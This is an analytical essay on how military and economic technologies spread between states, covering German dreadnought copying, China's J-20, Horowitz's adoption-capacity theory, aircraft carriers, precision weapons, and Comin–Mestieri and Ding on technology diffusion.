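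Germany seemed badly placed to respond. Until 1876 it bought most of its warships from Britain, and by 1906 it had little more than a decade of experience building modern ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the navy, feared that more expensive ships would break up the political coalition that supported his plans. German shipyards had known about the all-big-gun concept since 1903 but kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Tirpitz also obstructed research on turbines, and until 1910 the navy designed its aiming equipment for battles at around 6,000 yards, far too short a range for the new ships.

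Germany still caught up within three to five years. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some better than British ones. Six-inch armor from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight-inch British armor. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots hit, compared with 2.3% of German shots.

Matching Britain's ships did not bring Germany the influence Tirpitz wanted. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* points out that his fleet won no concessions from Britain and encouraged it to settle its disputes with France and Russia.

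China had far more help in copying the F-22, which entered service in 2005. Hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also examined an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999 and recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies. It had bought or licensed aircraft technology from Russia, Israel and Britain.

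China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2016 or 2017, taking about as long as the United States had taken with the F-22. Gilli and Gilli also considered the J-20 inferior. It has small wings near the nose that make it more visible to radar, which they took as a sign that its designers had not mastered the software that keeps a stealthier shape stable in the air. China had even more trouble with the engines: it spent some $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, yet the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three of the four J-20s at the 2018 Zhuhai air show flew on Russian engines.

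Copying saved some money. The article cites estimates that a J-20 costs $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million. It puts the saving at 14 to 20%, but those prices imply 16 to 30%. Neither range includes the cost of fixing the J-20's defects.

The comparison between Germany and China has a weakness, which is that Germany started from a stronger industrial position. According to American Affairs, other powers had caught up with British industry by the late nineteenth century, so Germany was already close to the frontier in steel and chemicals when it set out to copy the Dreadnought. Without foreign parts, China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet designs. Gilli and Gilli treat China as the easier test because its economy and military budget grew much faster than Germany's, but fast growth doesn't make up for a low starting point. Some of the difference between five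 years and twenty must come from the countries' starting points, and two cases are too few to tell how much.

### Objections to the argument

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated these conclusions in *Correspondence*, published in *International Security*, which had also published the article. Horowitz had earlier warned that closer ties between military and commercial technology could make weapons more "lootable", because armed forces could quickly reverse engineer systems that others had built. The Gillis counter that commercial factories have little use for stealth coatings or engines that fly at twice the speed of sound, so a strong civilian industry gives a country less of a head start than it did in 1914. Their argument is persuasive for jet engines, but much less so for weapons built mostly from commercial electronics and software.

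Political scientists most often told the Gilli brothers that a state with enough political will would find a way to copy a rival's weapons. Mauro Gilli answered in the Gady interview that will doesn't shorten the years of practice that some production methods require. He gave the example of China, which had wanted good fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent heavily on them. He added that imitation was still possible, but much harder than before.

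Robert Farley, a professor who replied to the article, objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The brothers responded in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place may be worth little in this field. A stealth aircraft has to hide from sensors that keep improving, so a small flaw can give it away, and the last improvements are the most difficult and expensive. This is a good answer for a duel between two aircraft, but in a war the side with the worse aircraft may have many more of them or find other ways to make up the difference.

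A follower can also try to defeat a weapon without copying it. Gady pointed out that an anti-ship missile costs roughly a million dollars or less, while an American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called the objection valid but replied that the United States could use the same approach, and that China was itself buying carriers, fighters and submarines, which would make little sense if missiles were enough. The objection still limits what the argument can show about power, because a leader might keep its monopoly on a weapon for decades and lose much of the benefit as rivals learn to counter it.

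### What has happened since 2019

CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, noted that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology but warned that China might, since its technology was advancing as fast as its economy.

The most visible change has been in production. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) collects outside estimates of the J-20 fleet. China had built about 50 by the end of 2019 and had about 195 in service by May 2024. In the autumn of 2025 an observer spotted the 300th, and the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, put production at about 120 a year. The military analyst Andreas Rupprecht believed that China had received around 500 by mid-2026, but going from 300 to 500 in less than a year would take a rate well above 120. Even at the lower rate, China has far more J-20s than the US Air Force has F-22s.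 The Air Force has 185, of which 143 are assigned to combat units.

The United States also has the F-35 stealth fighter, and Asia Times wrote in June 2025 that F-22s and F-35s together would outnumber China's J-20s by four to one. But many of those American aircraft would be far from a war in the Pacific. Brigadier General Doug Wickert of the US Air Force predicted that by 2027 China would have five modern stealth fighters for every three that the United States keeps west of the international date line.

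China has made slower progress on engines. It replaced the J-20's Russian engines with its own WS-10 series, and showed a J-20 with Chinese engines at Zhuhai in 2021. The more powerful WS-15 is supposed to let the aircraft sustain supersonic speed without an afterburner, which the F-22 could do in 2005. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. But Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that the two upgraded J-20As he identified at the air show rehearsal on December 4, 2026, still had WS-10-series engines. He thought the WS-15 might still have problems, or that China might consider the latest WS-10s good enough. It is unclear how many WS-15s are in service.

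Chinese state media present a more favorable picture. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth* (Li, 2026) quotes one commentator who says the domestic engines already allow sustained supersonic flight, and another who says China's air force is moving from following the leaders to being one. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) covers a study by Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force, who wrote that unreliable engines limit how often J-20s can fly. He also thought that the J-35, a newer Chinese fighter that closely resembles the F-35, reproduces the American aircraft's hardware better than its adaptable software and associated tactics. All of these people work for one of the two rivals or appear in its state media, and the J-20 and F-22 have never fought each other.

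China's delay has varied a lot from one achievement to the next:

| Achievement | United States | China | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stealth fighter in service | 1983 (F-117) | 2016–17 (J-20) | 33 to 34 years |
| Stealth fighter built for air combat | 2005 (F-22) | 2016–17 (J-20) | 11 to 12 years |
| J-20 fleet larger than today's F-22 fleet | – | About 2024 | 19 years after the F-22 entered service |
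| Stealth bomber in service | 1997 (B-2) | None by June 2025 | At least 28 years |

China has therefore closed the gap in numbers, but not clearly in quality. The Gillis were largely right about how catching up works. China flew its fighter for years on engines it knew were inadequate, built one prototype after another, and learned to manufacture at scale, rather than turning stolen files into a finished F-22. Foreign help mattered most where it came with training. Testimony in USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* named foreign investment as China's largest source of technology transfer and credited the transfer of skills with improving its manufacturing quality. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributed most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing technology in this way.

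The brothers were less accurate about how long the American lead would matter. They concluded that China would not erode it "any time soon", but within about five years China had more J-20s than the United States had F-22s. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (War on the Rocks, November 2018), they also doubted that China had caught up in stealth drones, which need even more complex software than fighters do. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reports that China has now publicized such a drone's first live-fire strike and its flights alongside J-16 and J-20 fighters. A publicity film is weak evidence of how well the drone would perform in combat, but the program has moved well beyond displaying a model at an air show.

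American decisions also narrowed the gap. The United States stopped making F-22s in 2011, so China could spend twenty years copying the aircraft and still face the same model in the same numbers. If the United States had kept building F-22s or replaced them with something better, the same Chinese effort would have left a larger gap.

### What a stolen file leaves out

A file can contain a scientific principle, a shape, a list of parts or the text of a program. It can also show a country that a rival's design works, which saves years of trying designs that don't. But a country can have the file first without being the first to build the weapon. A Soviet physicist explained how to reduce radar reflections in an open scientific journal in 1962, but the Americans built the first stealth aircraft.

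A country can lose the knowledge needed to make its own weapons, sometimes even when it has kept the records. In the 1980s the United States made a material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When it needed more, few records of the process had survived and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22 would cost $10 billion, even though it had all the designs. Part of that sum would have paid for ordinary expenses such as factory equipment, so the F-22 is weaker evidence than Fogbank.

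Unwritten knowledge can sometimes be written down. Craftsmen's skills were hard to transfer until manufacturers broke the work into simple tasks and described them. Ford let writers publish every detail of its assembly line, and the method spread to other industries. Andrea Gilli thought that 3D printing might have a similar effect on some components, since a printer needs exact instructions, but that it would not produce a whole engine or radar.

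Technologies differ in how much work a rival would still have to do after stealing every document about them. A country with good steelworks would have needed a few years to build a battleship in 1906, but decades to build a stealth fighter. An AI model is a file, so a thief with enough chips could run it at once, but would still need skilled people to build its successor.

The rival also has to finish that work before the technology is outdated. Kokotajlo made this argument about human engineers copying the products of much faster AI systems. A shipyard can't train a worker in much less than six years, even when the need is urgent.

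## What armed forces must pay and reorganize to adopt a new weapon

A country that has copied or bought a new weapon must still pay for enough of them, train people to use them and, in many cases, change how it plans to fight before it is any stronger. The French navy failed at this stage in the nineteenth century. Larsen (2018), in *Power and Arms*, a thesis on the spread of military innovations, recounts that between 1850 and 1880 France built the first ironclad warship, the first mechanically powered submarine and the first steel-hulled warship. French naval officers could not agree on how to fit such inventions into a strategy, and Britain stayed ahead at sea.

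Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that to adopt a new technology, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organization that can change to use it. He calls this "adoption-capacity theory". He considered copying fairly easy, so most of the delay in his account comes after that step.

### Money and the ability to change

The theory concerns major changes in how leading armed forces fight, and a new device alone does not count as one. Carrier warfare counts because it requires air crews, escorts and a plan for using them together, as well as the ship itself. Diffusion begins when the first user's actions reveal roughly what the innovation can do. Other states can then try to adopt it, look for a cheaper way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or become neutral.

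"Financial intensity" is Horowitz's term for the resources a state must raise to adopt an innovation, relative to its military budget or its whole economy. He judges it by the price of each unit and by whether the underlying technology has civilian uses. Civilian uses matter because they give private companies their own reasons to develop the technology. Financial intensity is low for a cheap weapon built on civilian technology, high for an expensive one built on purely military technology, and in between for the two mixed cases.

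A low unit price also makes a weapon easier to experiment with. Rifles existed for two hundred years before they appeared regularly on battlefields, because they were too expensive until industrial production. A B-2 bomber costs between one and two billion dollars, so an air force cannot experiment with it as freely as an army can with a rifle.

"Organizational capital" is harder to define and measure. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, describes it as the part of military strength that does not come from technology, namely doctrine, education and training. Organizations with a lot of it change more easily. He estimates it in three ways.

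He looks first at how an organization defines its "critical task", or main purpose. If it confuses that purpose with one method of achieving it, a new method will look like a threat. The US Army in Vietnam was committed to overwhelming firepower and measured success by counting enemy dead. President Kennedy had ordered it in the early 1960s to prepare for fighting guerrillas, and it had plenty of money, but according to Larsen it made only superficial changes to its training.

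Horowitz's second indicator is spending on experiments, which he takes from budgets. The third is the organization's age, following the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that organizations grow more rigid as their members acquire positions to defend. Horowitz measures the age of a state's armed forces by the years since the state's last change of regime or last defeat in a major war, assuming that such a shock clears away old habits.

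He also needs to know how much organizational capital an innovation requires, and he uses the first adopter's level as the measure. This measure is rough because the first adopter may have been more flexible than it needed to be, and the requirement may fall as others learn from its experience.

Before the First World War, the British navy's new battleships required gunnery officers to learn advanced mathematics, but those officers still expected to fight gun battles between large ships, as before. Submarines and torpedoes threatened that way of fighting, and Admiral John Fisher tried but failed to shift the navy toward them.

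### Which states gain

Combining the two demands gives four cases. Larsen reproduces Horowitz's predictions for each, along with his examples:

| | Little reorganization needed | Much reorganization needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Fast spread and a brief advantage for the first user (chemical weapons) | Medium spread, with a risk to established powers (Napoleonic warfare, blitzkrieg, suicide bombing) |
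| **High cost** | Medium spread that tends to strengthen established powers (nuclear weapons) | Slow spread and a large, lasting advantage for the first to master it (carrier warfare) |

Rich states do well when an innovation is expensive but familiar, because they can afford it and need not change much. They often do badly when an innovation is cheap but requires major reorganization. Horowitz borrowed this idea from studies of business. Research on makers of disk drives and semiconductor equipment found that large firms were good at improving their existing products but often failed when a new product required different routines. Judging from past experience, they thought the new product was unpromising, and employees whose standing depended on the old one resisted the change.

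Reorganization can also threaten a government. Archduke Charles of Austria wanted to copy Napoleon's reforms, which relied on mobilizing much of the population. Austria had a strategic need for the reforms and could have paid for them. But its rulers feared that mass mobilization would endanger the regime, and the reforms remained incomplete.

In the table, "slow" and "fast" rank innovations against one another, not by number of years. The theory is also better at explaining what states can do than what they want to do. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* points out that states spend from 1% to 10% of their output on their armed forces. A government that feels threatened can therefore afford weapons that an equally rich but less worried one cannot. The review adds that the number of adopters is a poor guide to the balance of power, since both the Swiss Guard and the Chinese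 army have rifles.

### Three navies and the aircraft carrier

The British navy was the first to use aircraft carriers in battle, during the First World War, and ended the war with far more and far better carriers than Japan or the United States. Tsukamoto's *Naval Air Operation* traces how Britain lost that lead. By 1939 its carriers and their aircraft were obsolete, and only the Japanese and American navies went on to wage full-scale air war across an ocean.

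Part of the reason was organizational. In 1918 Britain made its air force an independent service, which absorbed the navy's squadrons and pilots. From 1924 the two services shared control of carrier aviation, with the air force overseeing aircraft design and production. The navy lost interest in flying and was slow to rebuild its air arm even after the arrangement ended.

Britain also had bad luck and other priorities. The Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s let Japan and the United States convert large warships into carriers. Britain already had carriers, so it had to make do with its outdated ones for much of the period between the wars. The naval historian Geoffrey Till attributes Britain's lag mainly to geography. Germany could bomb London, so Britain could not spend its limited defense budget on naval aircraft alone, whereas the United States had few bases in the Pacific and needed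 carriers to get aircraft there. If Till is right, Britain fell behind more because it needed carriers less urgently than because its navy was rigid. The evidence from three navies is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Japan and the United States both kept naval aviation within their navies. The American Bureau of Aeronautics, under Rear Admiral William Moffett, lobbied the president and Congress against an independent air force. The Naval War College studied how to use carriers, and the fleet tested the college's ideas in exercises. From the late 1920s, Japan similarly linked its aviation department, staff college and an experimental air group at Yokosuka.

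Moffett's bureau also had to make flying a respectable career. About 90% of the US Navy's pilots were officers, and few would have stayed if command at sea had gone only to men trained on battleships. After a government board reviewed aviation policy in 1925, the navy reserved command of carriers and air stations for pilots. There were too few senior pilots at first, so the navy gave promising older officers a course in basic flying and transferred them to aviation. Capable young officers joined, and the aviators' influence in the navy grew with their rank.

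The United States owned aircraft carriers for years before it knew how to fight with them. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) recounts that in a 1929 exercise the carrier Saratoga made a surprise raid on the Panama Canal, and that in 1932 aircraft from the Lexington carried out a mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Evaluators saw the potential but focused on the operational problems. In 1939, Admiral Ernest King warned against using carriers for sustained attacks. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy had seven carriers and still treated them mainly as support for battleships.

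The attack on Pearl Harbor crippled the US Navy's battleship fleet in the Pacific, so carriers became its main offensive weapon by default. The Americans won at Midway in June 1942 despite poor coordination between their squadrons. Later that year, in the fighting around Guadalcanal, carriers operated alone or in loose pairs, with unreliable radio direction for their fighters and no standard formation. The navy lost two carriers, the Wasp and the Hornet, and a third was badly damaged.

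Officers then began to write down what had gone wrong. King's staff circulated two bulletins of lessons in March 1943. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman drafted rules for keeping several carriers together and coordinating their launches. By the middle of the year the Pacific Fleet had a common doctrine, so commanders could move a carrier between groups without retraining its crew. New radar displays and control rooms let officers follow a whole air battle at once. By early 1944, fifteen years after the Saratoga's raid but little more than a year after the defeats near Guadalcanal, the main American carrier force, Task Force 58, could attack continuously for as long as a raid required.

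Japan started the war with better carrier aircraft, more experienced pilots and a more refined doctrine. But its pilot training was narrow and slow, so it could not replace the elite crews it lost at Midway and afterwards. Jones attributes the American victory to faster learning, while earlier historians stressed the enormous output of American shipyards and the quality of the later aircraft. These explanations overlap, because the new ships would have achieved much less under the methods of 1942, and without replacements the American navy could not have survived the losses it learned from.

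### After 1945

Most naval powers did not try to adopt carrier warfare. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, summarizes his finding that carrier warfare was so demanding that an unusually large share of them left the competition, sided with the United States or looked for ways to counter its carriers. Submarines and anti-ship missiles became far more popular than carriers.

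The demands of carrier aviation also kept rising. According to Hone and Friedman, a committee of senior British officers concluded in the winter of 1944–45 that most carrier aircraft would soon be jets. Jets land faster than propeller aircraft and therefore need a different kind of ship. British engineers then developed the angled deck and the steam catapult, and the US Navy adopted both on a larger scale than Britain could afford. This was the second time that the United States gained most of the power from carrier technology that Britain had done much to invent.

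How long the American advantage in carrier warfare lasted depends on what counts as adoption. Horowitz set the standard at roughly a full American carrier group, meaning a very large carrier and its escorts. By that standard, the United States was still alone when his book came out in 2010, more than sixty years after Task Force 58 took shape. The Yale reviewer considers the standard too high and would count France's Charles de Gaulle as at least a near success. It would be more sensible to treat adoption as a matter of degree, with France and Britain partway there. But neither could have challenged the American fleet, so the choice of definition hardly affects an assessment of the balance of power.

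China is now trying to catch up. It commissioned its third carrier, its first with catapults, in November 2025. If the American experience is any guide, its navy will need years of practice before the ship can perform as well as its specifications suggest.

### Precision weapons and the system around them

The weapons that made the 1991 Gulf War so one-sided came from an American effort in the late 1970s and the 1980s to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces with better technology. These weapons included guided bombs, some of which American aircraft had already dropped in Vietnam. But a guided bomb is of little use without sensors to find the target, and communications and computers to get its location to a commander and a pilot before it moves. The innovation was to combine all of these, which took a lot of money and organization.

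Even the United States had not finished reorganizing by 1991. Larsen reports that the American admiral William Owens complained during the 1990s that sensors, communications and precision weapons had been developed as separate "stovepipes" and could not work together in battle. He called for a "system of systems" with compatible hardware and software. The army, navy and air force also had to learn to fight as one force and to spread out in smaller units that could deploy anywhere in the world.

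Such units need highly trained soldiers, which is difficult to reconcile with short-term conscription. For many countries, whether to replace conscripts with professionals was therefore a political choice as well as a military one. Governments have used conscription to hold diverse populations together, and in some countries military service brought political rights. A state that switches to professionals gives up some of these benefits.

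Other countries bought guided bombs long before they could run the whole system needed to use them. NATO's European members fought beside the United States over Kosovo in 1999. In June 2011, twenty years after the Gulf War, the alliance was eleven weeks into an air campaign against Libya, a weak opponent. The US defense secretary, Robert Gates, complained that many allies were already running short of munitions and that the United States had to make up the difference. These allies were rich and friendly to the United States, so neither poverty nor American secrecy explains much of the delay. Many of them saw little reason to spend more while they could rely on American help.

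Rivals had to build more of the system themselves. The American GPS satellites, which guide many precision weapons, became fully operational in 1995. China completed its own global network in 2020. Russia had a full set of satellites at about the same time as the United States, but let it decay for lack of money and did not restore it until 2011. Satellites are only one component, and no single date marks when a country has the whole system, but the delay for the main potential rivals was decades.

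In the meantime, the United States could defeat conventional armies quickly and with few losses of its own. In 1999 it and its allies forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo without a ground invasion. It helped to overthrow the Taliban government in Afghanistan within months in 2001, and its troops reached Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq in 2003. Its opponents then stopped fighting it with conventional armies. Insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq hid among civilians and used cheap explosives, and the United States spent years failing to impose the political order it wanted. Its lead in precision weapons lasted at least two decades, but it was worth much less against enemies who had adapted to it.

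### Does age make an organization rigid?

The most detailed criticism of Horowitz's theory concerns suicide bombing, a case he chose because the tactic is cheap but requires an organization to change a great deal. He cites an estimate of $150 for the hardware of one bomb. A group that adopts the tactic must recruit and train people differently, and it loses members in every attack. Almost every group should therefore be able to afford the tactic, and any differences in adoption should come from groups' ability to change.

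Horowitz found that younger groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Al-Qaeda, which had little history of attacks of its own, adopted it, while several of the best-established organizations of the 1970s, including the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not. He also found that groups learned from one another. Although al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, it sent people to learn from the Lebanese group Hezbollah before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa.

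Andrea and Mauro Gilli, whose work on copying weapons stressed complexity, disputed the result on age. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), they point out that Horowitz calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group no longer existed by then. A group active only in 1983 thus counted as 23 years old, and one active only in 2005 as one year old, although neither had had time to become bureaucratic.

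His measure therefore reflects when a group was founded rather than how rigid it was. Of the 233 groups in his data, 41 used suicide attacks, and 18 of those were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those 18 may have adopted the tactic because they were young and flexible, or because they formed among people who already admired it.

Horowitz replied that his core prediction was about when groups were founded. Those founded before suicide attacks appeared in the early 1980s would be less likely to adopt them than groups founded later, because they had older routines to give up. He ran new tests that accounted for when each group stopped operating and excluded groups that had disappeared before 1987. The Gillis welcomed the tests but answered that groups founded later had also seen many more suicide attacks to imitate, so the difference might have nothing to do with their internal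 organization.

The Gillis preferred to measure flexibility by a group's size, since much of the business research Horowitz drew on is about large firms rather than old ones. They found that larger groups were no less likely to adopt the tactic, and in some tests were more likely. Horowitz objected that his theory made no prediction about size and that the Gillis' categories were too broad, because they counted groups of 100 and 1,000 members together. His own tests of size gave results similar to theirs.

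A second disagreement is about motive. Horowitz assumed that all terrorist groups had some interest in suicide attacks because the tactic might help them survive, so he treated groups that did not adopt it as unable to. Gilli and Gilli argue in *The spread of military innovations* that groups turn to suicide attacks when they face an enemy with superior technology, which they measured by the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Once they included this measure, Horowitz's measure of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, which tanks do little to protect, and that the vehicle data ended in 2001, before the tactic was most common. The Gillis admitted that their measure was imperfect but thought that countries with better-protected patrols probably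 had better-protected buildings too.

The Gillis make the stronger argument about age, which is a poor measure for states as well. The United States had not changed its regime or lost a major war for generations before 1941, so its navy was old by Horowitz's measure, yet it adapted to carriers better than any other. An old organization may also have survived because it was good at adapting, as the Yale reviewer suggests. Horowitz's other two measures are more plausible but depend heavily on judgment, and a scholar who already knows which navy succeeded can easily find signs of flexibility in it. Horowitz recognized this danger and insisted on measuring an organization's capacity before the innovation appears.

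None of this refutes the broader claim that organizations limit adoption. The Gillis accept that claim and have argued that organizational problems slow the spread of drone warfare. The evidence for the broader claim comes mainly from detailed histories, such as that of the aircraft carrier, which identify the obstacles but don't show how often they decide the outcome.

### Fewer adopters, fewer powers

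When an innovation spreads slowly because it is hard to adopt, power tends to stay with the few states that can meet its requirements. Three navies had serious aircraft carrier forces between the wars, two could fight a full-scale carrier war in 1942, and only one could by the end of 1944. Slow adoption thus coincided with a move away from multipolarity at sea. If carriers had been cheap and easy to use, many more navies would have had them, and being first would have brought little advantage.

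The few states that successfully adopt a new weapon are not always the ones that invented it, as the experiences of Britain and France show. An early lead in using a weapon does not guarantee a later one either. Japan was ahead in 1941 but did not stay ahead. Forecasting who will be powerful therefore requires considering not only who has the best technology today, but also who can pay for it in quantity and who is willing to reorganize careers, budgets and plans around it.

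Cheap but disruptive innovations can upset an existing order, but in the short run they have sometimes made the world less multipolar. Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany each overran much of Europe before their enemies had reorganized. Both eventually lost to coalitions that had learned some of the same methods and could muster more people and resources. A newcomer may hold such an advantage for only a few years, but that can be long enough to conquer a neighbor.

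States that cannot adopt an innovation still have some effect on its value. Some rely on an ally for protection, which costs them some independence and adds to the leading power's influence. Others rely on submarines and missiles. This doesn't make them the leader's equals, but if many states can resist the leader on their own coasts, the world is less unipolar than a list of carrier fleets would suggest.

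Armed forces can also change faster under threat than their peacetime delays suggest. The US Navy changed more in the year and a half after Guadalcanal than in the decade before Pearl Harbor. It could do so because it already had ships and trained officers, and shipyards were building more ships. A rival that has bought the equipment but uses it badly may therefore be much closer to the leader than it looks, though one that has yet to build the equipment cannot catch up just by reorganizing.

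## Getting a technology and using it widely

A country's ability to build ships and weapons in large numbers depends on how widely its economy uses new technology. Economists have measured that use in far more countries, and over a longer period, than the military histories cover.

In 1820, average income in the West (17 rich countries, including Japan and Australia) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere. By 2000 it was 7.2 times. Yet over the same period, new inventions reached poor countries sooner and sooner. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, showed how both could happen.

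### Late arrival and light use

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning machines of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. For each technology they had yearly figures on either its output, such as tons of steel, or the number of machines a country had, such as computers. Plotted against time and adjusted for the size of the economy, these figures form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The curves for different countries have much the same shape but different positions on the graph.

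If one country gets its first telephones 20 years after another, its adoption curve lies 20 years to the right, and it reaches every level of use 20 years later. This horizontal shift gives the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. If both countries start in the same year but the second settles at half as many telephones relative to the size of its economy, its curve lies lower, and the gap does not close over time. This vertical shift gives the intensity of use.

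Comin and Mestieri use the way a curve bends to separate when a country started using a technology from how intensively it uses it. A curve flattens most in its early years, so a country whose curve is still flattening fast must have started recently. After accounting for the start date, they treat the remaining vertical distance as a difference in intensity and compare it with the Western average for the same technology.

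Adoption lags averaged 42 years and ranged from 130 years for spinning machines to six for the internet. Comin and Mestieri put the average intensity of use in non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level. That figure may be too high, because the average in the table behind it includes Western countries. Without them, it would be about 36%.

The averages hide two opposite trends. The lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted to their estimates imply roughly these values for technologies invented at the start and end of the period:

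| Year of invention | Lag in the West | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The rest of the world waited about 42 years longer than the West for a technology invented in 1820, but only three or four years longer for one invented in 1983. Over the same period, the intensity with which non-Western countries used technologies fell by more than half relative to the West's.

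Comin and Mestieri estimated the effect on incomes by putting the two trends into a model of economic growth, without adjusting the trends to fit the income data. In the model, the income gap between the West and the rest grew 2.95-fold from 1820 to 2000. The real gap grew 3.9-fold, so the model reproduced about 75% of the increase. Late arrival and light use contributed about equally to the gap's growth during the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, faster arrival narrowed the income gap, but the widening gap in use more than offset this. If relative intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

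Comin and Mestieri say they did not try to explain why use diverged. Their measure of intensity reflects everything that limits a technology's use once it has arrived, such as taxes, missing roads, scarce credit, or interest groups that get the government to obstruct it. Some of these are both causes and consequences of poverty. The main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri let demand rise faster than income, intensity outside the West still fell behind, by 0.44% instead of 0.50% for each year later that a technology was invented. They discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

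The study's main limitation for questions about the balance of power is that it compares rich countries with poor ones. It classes Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States all as Western, so it is of little use for understanding rivalry among them. The results do show that a technology can reach all countries quickly and still widen the gap between rich and poor ones.

### Ding's theory of how economic leadership changes hands

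The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar distinction to great powers in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy* that includes a reply from Ding.

Ding's book is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. He argues that economic leadership passes to the state that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy, whether or not that state invented it. He argues against the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a state rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

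A general-purpose technology does little for an economy until people have adapted it to thousands of particular jobs. A few brilliant scientists can invent it, but adapting it takes many ordinary engineers in factories, railroads and offices, so Ding expects states that train engineers broadly to do best. Adapting the technology takes decades, and then productivity rises across the whole economy rather than in one or two industries. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom they produced in the United States came in the 1990s.

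Britain is Ding's first case. During the First Industrial Revolution, mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. These gave Britain a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, and mechanization spread well beyond the textile mills and steam engines that leading-sector theorists stress.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the more celebrated scientists and led the new chemical industry, but the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal parts to shape and were useful to almost any manufacturer. American factories used them to make interchangeable parts in one industry after another. The United States also applied basic chemical processes across many industries, although Germany had made more of the discoveries.

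Japan did not overtake the United States, although the leading-sector theory implied that it would, because Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other advanced industries by the 1980s. Computers spread further through the American economy, especially in services, and productivity grew faster in the United States. Ding attributes the wider spread of computers to broader American training in software engineering. He also tested the link between software skills and computer use statistically in a larger group of countries.

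In all three cases, rivals knew about the technology and could get it. The advantage went to the country that used it sooner and more widely, and slow adoption gave that country time to pull ahead. Each winner became the largest or most productive of several great powers, but none could overpower all the others. The theory therefore explains who leads better than it explains whether anyone dominates.

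### Objections and replies

Daniel Drezner objected that the theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and if green energy ends up more widely used than AI, different institutions may matter. Ding pointed to a method that counts how many kinds of technology appear among patents that mention an invention. This method can show that the invention is already spreading across fields, but not how far it will spread.

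Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised a similar difficulty about training. They wanted Ding to specify which institutions work before seeing which countries succeeded. He conceded that he had not, and that the institutions ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but said that they all spread engineering knowledge. This leaves his theory as easy to fit to known outcomes as Horowitz's account of flexible armed forces.

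The reviewers also wanted more politics in the book. New technology creates losers, who may try to stop it, and Drezner found no discussion of the trade-offs that governments face. Wei and Solingen cited the Trump administration's efforts to block renewable energy as an example. They also asked how far a state can spread a technology at home if it depends on foreign suppliers, and why leading powers sometimes let rivals have their technology, as the United States did with China for decades. Ding agreed that these questions needed more work. He suggested that policies to spread a technology may lack champions because their benefits are diffuse, while a favored industry knows exactly what it stands to gain.

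David Kang offered a simpler explanation, that Japan failed because it had too few people. He put its population in the 1990s at a third of the American level, so it would have needed three times the American income per person to match the US economy. Ding's estimate of about half is closer, since the United States then had 250 to 280 million people and Japan about 125 million. But Japan would still have needed about twice the American income per person.

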